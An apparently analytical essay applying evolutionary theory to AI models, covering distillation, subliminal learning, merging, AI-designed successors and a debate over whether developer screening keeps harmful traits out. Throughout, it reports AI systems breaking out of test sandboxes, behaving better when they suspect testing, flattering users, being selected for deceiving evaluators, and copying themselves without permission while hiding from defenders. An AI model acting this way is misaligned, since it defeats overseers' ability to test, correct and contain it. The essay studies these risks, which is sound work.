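λ = f_max × (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

where f_max is the fitness at the peak, d is the number of traits, and ν is the variance of the mutations divided by the square of the peak's width. Take two traits and a narrow peak with a fitness of 2 and a ν of 1. The population there grows by a factor of 0.76. A peak half as high but ten times as wide has a ν of 0.01 and a factor of 0.90, so the lower peak wins. With exact copying, ν is zero for both, and the higher peak wins by 2 to 1.

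Biological selection favours designs that still work after small changes, but selection among AI systems that are copied exactly does not. A system that performs very well with one particular prompt could outcompete the others even if changing a few words would ruin its performance.

Exact copying limits progress because it produces no new variants. Harris derives the geneticist R. A. Fisher's result that, without mutation, average fitness rises each generation by the variance of fitness divided by its average. Once the best of the original variants has taken over, the variance is zero and selection has no further effect until someone adds another variant.

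### Replacing a whole population at once

When a company changes the default model of its chatbot, everyone who uses the default gets the new model within days. Suppose a new version handles 1% of a company's traffic in a test and all of it in the next generation. If each running copy counts as a member of the population, the new version has 100 times the average fitness and the old version has zero fitness. The standard deviation of relative fitness, σ_w, is then 9.95, and the standard deviation of a trait that only the new version has is 0.0995. The product of the two is the most that selection can change the trait's share, 99 percentage points, and it equals the actual change from 1% to 100%.

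The limit still holds here but no longer restricts anything. In the chatbot market, σ_w between companies was only about 0.09 to 0.15 per two months, because users switch a few at a time. But this company replaced 99% of its running copies in one generation, far more than the 10% that Haldane thought an animal species could sustain.

The limit in bits is more useful when applied to candidates instead of copies. A company that picks one of eight finalists supplies three bits of selection, no matter how many people receive the winner. Mass replacement therefore helps a trait reach users faster, but it doesn't help selection produce more complicated traits.

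One release can also carry the same traits into several products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic offers it to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Any trait in the shared weights became available to both groups at once. The new models also cost less than their predecessors and produce text up to 30% faster, so customers have reasons to switch that are unrelated to the models' other traits.

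Customers who select a model by name can keep using an old version for as long as the company offers it. Models on Vercel's gateway have a half-life of six weeks, so "overnight" applies to changes in a default, not to the whole market. A company can also reverse a replacement by reloading old weights, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its most flattering version of GPT-4o, whereas a species can't bring back a gene variant that has died out.

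### Retrained successors

A successor can differ from its predecessor in a trait that selection never affected. Anthropic has tested several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The independent evaluator METR (2026) published its tests of Mythos 5 on 9 June, and Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, so the rate fell more than tenfold between Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 in about three and a half months.

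Selection among copies of Mythos 5 could not have done this, since every copy had the same weights. Even in a mixed population where 39% of systems had the habit, a 10% advantage for systems without it would take about 31 generations to reduce that share to 3.1%, or more than five years at two months per generation. In the Price equation, a change made by retraining belongs to the transmission term.

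Retraining doesn't always improve a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the version between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, describes its results on standard safety evaluations as mixed compared with Mythos 5's. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. The fall in the sandbox rate may overstate the improvement. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and a model that suspects a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere.

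Besides changing traits directly, retraining weakens selection. Suppose users prefer flattering chatbots, so that the chatbots which leave successors flatter in 15 percentage points more of their answers than the average chatbot. If each successor keeps only a fraction h of its parent's difference from the average, the next generation gains 15h points instead of 15. Each later retraining multiplies what remains by h again. When selection adds D points in every generation, the total gain approaches

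hD / (1 − h)

The fraction h is the heritability of the trait. If h is 0.5 and D is 15, selection can hold the average at most 15 points above the level that the developers' training would produce on its own. If h is 0.2, selection can hold it at most four points above that level. With exact copies, h is 1, and the gains keep adding up until every answer is flattering.

Heritability differs between traits. Even a model trained from scratch can inherit a trait through the data and rewards that its developer reuses. This may be why the goblin metaphors in OpenAI's models lasted through several releases. Among open models, Laufer and colleagues found that models one generation apart were more alike than models two generations apart. A developer could estimate the heritability of flattery or deception by running the same behavioural test on many models and their successors.

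### Learning from a rival's answers

Bacteria can take up genes from unrelated bacteria, including genes for antibiotic resistance. Distillation does something similar for AI models. A developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the useful answers, and trains its own "student" model on them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a typical project. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model made by Alibaba.

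Suppose that in each generation, one developer in five trains its model on answers from a randomly chosen rival's model. Its model picks up a certain trait whenever the rival's has it, and never loses the trait. If p is the share of models that currently have the trait, that share rises by 0.2 × p(1 − p) per generation, almost the same as under selection with a coefficient of 0.2. The trait goes from 1% to 99% of models in about 46 generations, but no lineage has to fail along the way, so Haldane's cost of selection is zero.

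A trait can spread through copying between developers even if it harms the products that have it. If products with the trait leave 5% fewer descendants than their rivals, but a fifth of rival developers copy a random model in each generation, a rare trait still grows by about 14% per generation (1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14). If every developer copies the same leading model instead, a trait in that model can reach all of them in a single generation.

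In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude by collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Even if each exchange supplied only one bit of information, the total would be 16 million bits, compared with the 4.8 bits a developer supplies by keeping one of 27 finished models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

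In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation in a joint advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies consider distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They say that Z.ai, the maker of GLM 5.2, had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-year.

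China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers around the world use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

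Everyone quoted has an interest in the answer, and the exact totals are hard to check. But both sides agree that AI models routinely learn from one another, which is what matters most for how fast traits spread. It is less clear which traits are copied. Whoever does the copying chooses the questions, so they can target coding skill and ignore the rest. Anthropic expects distilled models to lose the original's safeguards, though it gives no measurements. A student model could still pick up habits that appear in the answers it is trained on, such as flattery or unjustified confidence.

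### Traits hidden in the data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a trait from data that doesn't visibly contain it, an effect they named *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They throw away any answer that contains anything but numbers, then train the student on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often answers "cat".

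*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) explains that the mathematical argument for the original result assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights. Under that condition, learning to imitate the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in the same general direction as the change that gave the teacher its trait. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights.

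Tang and colleagues tested this condition with small models and found that it makes a large difference but isn't strictly necessary. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any student in the control group. The median gain in the probability of naming that animal was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% of students did, and the median gain was 0.8 points. When teacher and student came from different model families, Pythia and OLMo, 14% did, and the median gain was 2.5 points.

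Other results on unrelated models conflict. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for any of three animals did not transfer between an OLMo model and a Qwen model in either direction. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT and removed all such names from its answers. A Gemma student trained on 100,000 examples still ranked "GPT" first when asked about its own identity. The same happened with four other invented identities, but preferences for animals and plants transferred more weakly. Using an unrelated base model therefore reduces the risk but does not remove it.

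The training method matters too. Nief and colleagues argued that the effect depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all of a model's weights, and that it disappears when developers train the whole model. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute this. They found that a fully trained student can also acquire a teacher's trait, but needs far more data. After training on 25,800 lists of numbers from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest possible add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trainable. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model.

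A trait acquired this way can be easy to miss if a developer tests the model under only one system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. Up to 98% of the student's answers mentioned wolves under that prompt, but fewer than 1% did under Qwen's standard prompt.

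Companies probably pass hidden traits to their own later models more easily than to rivals' models. Successive versions may share a base model, and the developer has access to the teacher's inner workings. In a second set of experiments, Tang and colleagues had students write text, then trained them on the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token. With this method, traits also passed between different models, with no consistent advantage for students that shared the teacher's base. A chatbot's developer can use this method, but a rival who sees only the chatbot's answers can't. Subliminal learning would then make traits more heritable than one would expect from reading the training data. Most of these experiments concern favourite animals, though, and a harmful habit might transfer more or less easily.

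### Merging models

Developers can also merge two or more models into one by combining their weights. The simplest method averages the corresponding weights, which requires models of the same design and usually works best when they descend from the same base model. Laufer and colleagues compare merging to sexual reproduction with two or more parents. They found that merging was considerably rarer on Hugging Face than other ways of deriving a model.

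In MacKay's model, recombination lets a sexual species improve on the order of √G positions per generation. Merging AI systems by averaging their weights doesn't offer the same speed, because it quickly removes most of the variation that selection acts on. A child inherits each gene variant whole from one parent or the other, which keeps the variety in the population, whereas an averaged weight lies halfway between the parents' weights. If random pairs of models merge this way, the variance of each weight halves every generation, and after ten generations less than a thousandth of it remains.

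Other methods take some parts of the network from one model and the rest from another, which is closer to recombination. They could raise the speed limit if the benefits of the parts add up. But the parts of a neural network depend heavily on one another, and MacKay's rate doesn't hold when parts are useless outside their original network. When an exchange works, it can also separate a useful ability from an unwanted trait that would otherwise spread with it.

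### Systems that design their successors

In November, METR (2026) judged it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Harris's model, published in April, concerns a future in which AI systems design their own successors while people still decide how much computing power each system gets.

The model arranges all possible programs in an endless tree. Each program proposes successors with certain probabilities, and no line of descent returns to an earlier program. This differs from the usual picture of mutation, in which small random changes can reverse each other. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power people give to its successors, so people control fitness but not which successors a program proposes.

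Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the *lineage exponent*, the factor by which all of a program's descendants together multiply per generation, averaged over a very long time. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and descendants with a fitness of 1.5. After one generation, A's lineage is three times as large as B's. By the fourth, B's is larger (1.5³ ≈ 3.4, compared with 3), and A's share then shrinks towards zero. The lineage exponents are 1 for A and 1.5 for B, so an evaluator who looked only at current performance would wrongly choose A.

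A descendant's exponent can never exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's already includes the best that any of its descendants can achieve. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1, and each program has two possible successors, one fitter and one less fit. The first step changes fitness by 1/2, the next by 1/4, and so on. A lineage whose first step goes up can approach a fitness of 2, but one whose first step goes down can never exceed 1. Over time, every branch that has taken a downward step dwindles to a negligible share. An early design decision can therefore determine whether a lineage dwindles, long before the decision's effect on performance becomes large.

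Fitness doesn't necessarily rise in this tree, because a program may design only worse successors. Harris proves that if fitness has an upper bound, average fitness reaches its maximum under a condition called η-*locking*. This condition requires every program to have at least a probability η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only further copies of itself.

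The proof compares growth rates. A locked line with fitness f multiplies by f each generation. Unlocked programs lose at least a share η of their successors to locked lines, so without new arrivals they can multiply by at most 1 − η times the maximum fitness. Some locked lines have fitness arbitrarily close to the maximum, so the best of them outgrow everything else. Average fitness approaches the maximum and locked copies take over nearly the whole population, after which redesign contributes almost nothing.

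Locking relies on exact copying, which genes lack. The theorem includes no estimate of how long locking takes. In a simple case where all programs have the same fitness and η is 0.1, the unlocked share falls by a tenth each generation and drops below 1% after 44 generations.

Harris then gives each program a capability part and a deception part, which evolve independently. Their contributions to fitness add up, for example because human evaluators reward both real usefulness and the appearance of it. Under η-locking with bounded fitness, both parts reach their maximum. If capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 0.2, the highest possible fitness is 10.2, and only a program with the most of both can reach it.

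The result describes where such a population ends up, and the formulas for selection can show how fast it gets there. Among fully capable programs, the most deceptive would leave 2% more copies than honest ones. Selection alone would need about 464 generations to take them from 1% to 99% of the population, which is 77 years at two months per generation but only 15 months if a generation lasts a day. Programs that design their successors could reach that point much sooner by deliberately making each successor more deceptive. Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective tests, which would remove the reward for fooling evaluators but not the reward for gaming the tests.

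High average fitness doesn't guarantee safety either. Harris points out that if one bad program can cause unlimited harm, the expected outcome can be catastrophic even when nearly all programs approach maximum fitness.

Harris calls the model extremely simplified. Its programs don't communicate, form coalitions, or adjust their designs in response to what people and other programs do. The model also leaves out merging and the partial reuse of earlier systems, so a lineage can't learn from its rivals as real models do through distillation. The deception result depends on capability and deception evolving separately. If deceptive programs tended to design worse successors, for instance, selection might not maximise both.

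When people keep a fraction f of AI-designed programs, selection still supplies only log₂(1/f) bits of information per generation. But a designer can put many more bits into a successor in one step, and the formulas for selection don't limit how many. The table shows how each difference affects the speed limits.

| Difference from genes | Effect on the speed limit | What still restricts the change |
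|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | Leaves the bits per generation unchanged, but raises the total that selection can build up and maintain | The supply of new variants |
| Replacement of a default model | Voids the limit on calendar time within one company | The number of candidates the company chose from |
| Retraining | Lowers what selection can accumulate, but voids the limit on change as a whole | Heritability for selection, and developers' choices for everything else |
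| Distillation | Voids it, since no lineage has to fail | Which answers the copier collects, and how long training takes |
| Subliminal learning | Voids it mainly between related models | A shared base model, the training method and the amount of data |
| Merging | Averaging lowers it, and exchanging whole parts may raise it | How strongly the parts depend on one another |
| Successors designed by AI | Voids the limit on change as a whole, but not on selection among the designs | The designers' abilities, and the computing power people provide |

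## Does selection by developers keep harmful traits out?

Developers can make an unwanted trait decline by removing a fairly small fraction of its carriers each generation, as long as their tests catch every version of it. If carriers leave 10% more copies than their rivals, removing just over 9% of them is enough. Whether developers have this kind of control has been in dispute since 2023. Hendrycks expects competition to erode it. *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, compares AI systems to domestic animals, whose breeders decide which traits survive.

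### The case for selfish AI

Hendrycks bases his argument on two premises, that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals because a lioness without young cubs mates sooner, so a gene that made lions care for all cubs would not last long.

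The second premise depends on competition weakening human control. Companies give work to AI agents because agents cost less than people. At first somebody checks the results, but after months or years without a correction, the company drops the checks to save money. Owners also set different rules. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it sometimes earns more, and others copy it. Once agents help to develop their successors, people also lose influence over the next generation. Hendrycks concludes that safe AI from some developers won't be enough, because less scrupulous systems from others will outcompete it.

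Hendrycks's argument gives a direction for selection but no rate, and it depends on the assumption that breaking rules earns more than it costs. Fines and lost customers could make the selection coefficient negative. Hendrycks also proposes constraints on what agents may do and institutions that encourage cooperation, so even on his account the outcome isn't fixed.

### Breeding instead of blind selection

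Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but they think meeting those conditions is not enough to predict that AI systems will be selfish. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of a *Darwinian space*, which places evolving populations according to how closely their evolution resembles the textbook case. Its dimensions include how faithfully members copy themselves, whether small changes have small effects on success, and how much success depends on a member's own features rather than luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they don't mutate, although some spread more than others.

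AI development is far from textbook natural selection in several respects. Improvements pass between unrelated lineages, and new versions often differ greatly from old ones. Most importantly, engineers can partly foresee what a change will do. They choose the variations as well as the survivors, and they can aim for docility and obedience. Boudry and Friederich also use analogies with nuclear energy and aviation to argue that fierce commercial competition is not the same as blind selection.

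An essay on Human Progress describes how breeders select ruthlessly against aggression in dogs. A dog that attacks a person is put down or at least not allowed to breed. Most breeds are therefore friendly, even after thousands of years of selection.

Some of these differences make AI evolution less Darwinian but no safer. Distillation mixes lineages, but it can also spread a harmful trait through an industry without any product failing. Developers' foresight helps, but only against traits they look for and want to avoid. In the later essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry says that companies, regulators and consumers push AI to be obedient and helpful, "even to the point of being annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". He treats sycophancy as evidence of successful domestication, but it is one of the traits that people worry about.

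### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned about *evolvable AI* in PNAS. According to their abstract on The Living Library, the term covers AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can evolve. In a *breeder* scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, while in an *ecosystem* scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Ecosystems reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even when the evolving systems are very simple.

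Boudry accepts this distinction and gives Tierra as an example of a digital ecosystem. In this program, pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites have evolved in it, and so have parasites of those parasites. The two sides disagree about newer methods such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think such methods bring AI closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the coding tests, so they still decide which agents have successors.

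The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* warns that AI systems could evolve quickly because they could pass on what they have learned and improve themselves by design, instead of waiting for a beneficial mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* adds that a language model might predict which function it needs to survive, then find code for it. Both kinds of change fall under the transmission term of the Price equation, so the limits on how fast selection can act don't apply to them.

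The three researchers also think the comparison with animals is misleading. Farmers bred cows for milk and dogs for their coats, and neither trait affects whether people can control the animals' reproduction. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may be what a system needs to escape control. If so, ability and loss of control would be correlated traits.

Boudry's counterexample is chess computers, which have improved for decades and now far outplay any human without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence about agents that can write code and use the internet, because a chess program can only play chess. The sharp fall in sandbox-breaking between Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 is better evidence. Even if more capable models tend to be harder to control, retraining can at least sometimes outweigh that tendency, unless the newer model behaved better only because it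 suspected it was being tested.

Another objection is that developers are not the only breeders. Anyone can copy and modify a model with open weights, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions succeed. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that this looks more like ecology than husbandry, and that platforms may select for engagement or for evading filters after the original developer has selected for docility. Boudry still considers this breeding, since thousands of medieval farmers shaped their crops without a central programme. He thinks the variety of aims makes it less likely that all systems will converge on one selfish type.

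That argument works only if the aims vary, and many companies that compete for attention want the same thing from their chatbots. Boudry compares harmful products of this kind to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive, and attributes the harm to human intentions rather than blind evolution. This distinction matters for assigning blame but doesn't affect how fast the trait spreads, which depends on how many more copies systems with the trait leave than systems without it.

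### Judging by behaviour

Boudry condensed these objections into a commentary in PNAS in July 2026. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but called the "assessment of how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime" overstated. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded that even breeding can go wrong. They argued that as AI systems become more complex, people will be able to evaluate only their outward behaviour (their *phenotype*), and that tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures.

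Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that this is "probably true, and not without risk", but notes that dog breeders knew nothing about genetics for millennia either. The comparison is reassuring for traits that show up often. An aggressive dog will usually growl or bite before it has many puppies. But an AI model with a fault that appears once in a million tasks could pass its tests and be running as a million copies the next day.

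The two sides also disagree about deception. Boudry argues that deception in biology helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, whereas a deployed language model's future copying doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. In his view, apparent deception is mostly the model continuing the kinds of stories it learned from human writing. He adds that laboratories retrain models that behave this way, so the behaviour reduces a model's success. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives a system leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training.

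Boudry is right that most apparent deception in language models didn't evolve, but the claim that it never affects which models get copied is too strong. A model's answers can affect which model a company keeps, even if the model has no goals. For example, OpenAI released its most flattering version of GPT-4o after users preferred it in tests.

In a 2026 article in *Philosophy of Science*, Ramsey and Tao deny that selfishness is the source of the danger. The token market of Pilgrim and colleagues fits that view, since accuracy fell there without any agent gaining at another's expense. Whether developers can keep a harmful trait out depends on how much success comes with the trait and how often developers catch it.

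### How much screening is enough?

The following calculation comes from none of the participants. Suppose that carriers of a trait leave 1 + s copies for every copy a rival leaves, and that developers remove a fraction d of the carriers in each generation before they can be copied. The ratio of carriers to rivals then changes each generation by a factor of

k = (1 + s)(1 − d)

The trait declines when k is below 1, which means that

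d > s / (1 + s)

The threshold is 9% when s = 0.1 and 50% when s = 1. Developers can therefore stop a trait that doubles the number of copies only if they catch more than half of its carriers every time. False alarms raise the threshold. If the test also removes 5% of harmless systems, developers need to catch 14% of the carriers when s = 0.1.

Screening below the threshold still slows a trait's spread. With s at 0.1 and no screening, a trait takes 96 generations to go from 1% to 99%. Removing 5% of carriers each generation raises that to 209 generations, or from 16 years to 35 if a generation lasts two months. Above the threshold, the trait declines, but the decline can be slow. At a removal rate of 15%, a trait held by half the population takes 68 generations to fall to 1%, compared with eight at a rate of 50%.

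A trait can also keep coming back, because retraining recreates it or because a developer picks it up from a rival's model. If a fraction u of trait-free successors acquires the trait in each generation, a steady share p must satisfy p = (kp + u(1 − p)) / (1 − p + kp), where the division restores the population to full size. As long as u is smaller than 1 − k, the trait settles at

p = u / (1 − k)

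The table gives this share for u = 1%, counted among new systems just before screening.

| Carriers removed per generation (d) | Remaining share, s = 0.1 | Remaining share, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Trait takes over | Trait takes over |
| 20% | about 8% | Trait takes over |
| 50% | about 2% | Trait takes over |
| 60% | about 2% | about 5% |
| 90% | about 1% | about 1% |

Once screening is well above the threshold, more screening barely changes the share of new systems that have the trait, because in nearly all of them the trait arose anew and was not inherited. More screening does reduce the number of systems with the trait that reach users. Preventing the trait from reappearing, for example by correcting a faulty training reward, lowers both the share and the number.

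Whether a small remaining share is acceptable depends on the harm. If 1% of chatbots flatter their users too much, people can still choose from the other 99%. But if 1% of agents could shut down a power grid, the danger would still be serious despite the trait's decline. Müller and colleagues therefore appeal to the precautionary principle and want regulators to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that precaution can also cause harm, citing opposition to nuclear energy, which prolonged the use of deadlier fossil fuels. Even so, Boudry takes seriously a narrower principle against catastrophic and irreversible risks.

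### Do the tests detect the trait?

A test doesn't have to be very good to keep d above 9%, even for an uncommon fault. If a fault appears in a fraction f of tasks, a model that has it passes n independent test tasks with a probability of about e^(−nf). The threshold then becomes

n > ln(1 + s) / f

For a fault that appears once in 10,000 tasks, 953 test tasks are enough when s is 0.1, and 6,931 are enough when s is 1. A fault that appears once in a million tasks requires a hundred times as many test tasks, which is still feasible when the tasks are short and automated.

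However, these numbers describe a large population over many generations. With 953 test tasks, a model that has the fault still passes about nine times out of ten. If only five companies build leading models and one of those models has the fault, it will probably reach customers, and a single release may be enough to cause a catastrophe. The calculation supports Boudry on common, tolerable faults and Müller and colleagues on rare, disastrous ones.

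It also assumes that every carrier is equally easy to catch. Suppose 1% of carriers have a version of the trait that the test can't detect, and the test removes half of the others each generation. With s at 0.1, the number of carriers relative to rivals falls to about 3% of its starting level within nine generations. By then, most of the remaining carriers have the undetectable version. The number then rises, passing its starting level after 49 generations. At two months per generation, developers would see the trait decline for a year and a half, but their test would not detect its recovery over the next nearly seven years.

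This is a slow version of antibiotic resistance, and developers would have years to write a better test, but they would have to know that they needed one. A test can even add to a harmful trait's selective advantage, s, if it scores the trait as desirable, as the tests did with deceptive beliefs in Eicher's simulation.

### Do all developers apply them?

Strict testing by some developers doesn't make up for a lack of testing by others. Suppose developers who remove 60% of carriers own half of all carriers, and developers who don't test own the rest. The average removal rate is 30%, more than three times the threshold for s = 0.1. The number of carriers relative to rivals falls by 30% over two generations, but then rises and passes its starting level in the eighth.

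The average removal rate is misleading because it falls as developers that don't test come to own more of the remaining carriers. After two generations, they own 86% of them, and the average has dropped to about 8%. The trait keeps declining only if screening exceeds the threshold in every lineage that can grow. Hendrycks's worry about the least scrupulous developers is therefore justified whenever their products gain from the trait and customers can easily switch to them.

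If some developers don't test for harmful traits, regulators or large buyers could compensate by refusing untested systems. They wouldn't need to test everything themselves, but they would need a way to stop untested products from winning customers. Open-weight models are the hardest case, since anyone can remove a safeguard after the original developer has finished testing.

### Do buyers want it?

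If buyers can see a trait and dislike it, its selection coefficient s is negative, and the trait declines even without screening. Boudry's comparison with dogs fits such traits best. Few customers want an assistant that ignores instructions or deletes files without asking, so a developer loses nothing by removing these habits.

The comparison is weakest for traits that please the buyer and harm someone else. A buyer may want an agent that breaks the law for its owner, or a sales assistant that misleads the owner's customers. Buyers can also favour a trait by accident because it comes with abilities they want, which is called hitchhiking. If an unwanted habit comes with abilities that lead to 50% more copies of a model, developers have to remove more than a third of the models with the habit to make it less common.

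Demand for a trait can lower d as well as raise s, because a developer who finds the trait must still decide to remove it, and that is harder when the trait sells. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update despite objections from its own staff, so detection alone did not raise d in that case.

Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has created strong incentives for better alignment, and that models have scored better on alignment tests over time. This is good evidence about traits that the tests measure and customers dislike, but much weaker evidence about traits that customers like or that appear only after months of use.

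### Systems that copy themselves without permission

Both sides agree that the breeding argument fails once AI systems reproduce without human permission. Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent AI competing in this way could be a grave danger. Boudry also thinks it plausible that some systems will eventually "go feral", either by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose. According to Open Forum, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recognise that breeder-like control makes a catastrophe less likely.

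They disagree about how close such systems are. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction, or exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that these abilities didn't arise through evolution, but think the abilities make uncontrolled evolution possible. Boudry expects selfish drives to require thousands or even millions of generations of blind selection. At one generation an hour, 5,000 generations take seven months and a million take 114 years, so the estimate is reassuring only at its upper end.

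AI systems descended from domesticated ones might stay docile for a while. A reader of Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. But if systems that help people leave 5% fewer copies and a generation lasts an hour, their share would fall from 99% to 37% in about four days.

In a feral population, d is the fraction of copies that defenders find and delete. Suppose there are a million copies of an agent, their number doubles every day, and defenders delete 90% of the copies they can recognise each day. One copy in 10,000 has a variation that hides it. After four days, only about 3,200 copies are left, but half of them are hidden. By the fourteenth day, there are more than a million again. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, imperfect control selects, as a general rule, most strongly for traits that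 enable escape.

Boudry accepts this rule but expects defenders to face an arms race rather than defeat. They have fought computer viruses for decades and usually update their tools long before a virus infects every computer. In the example, they would have about ten days to learn to recognise the hidden copies before the population recovered. Boudry also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. That is less reassuring, because a parasite usually needs living hosts, while a feral agent needs working computers and electricity and might compete with people for them without depending on people's health.

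The practical proposals differ less than the forecasts. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want complete, central human control over AI reproduction, and Boudry endorses their proposed ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't yet apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems because nobody has defined a measurable threshold between them. They propose adding to existing checks an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine both the model and the whole system around it.
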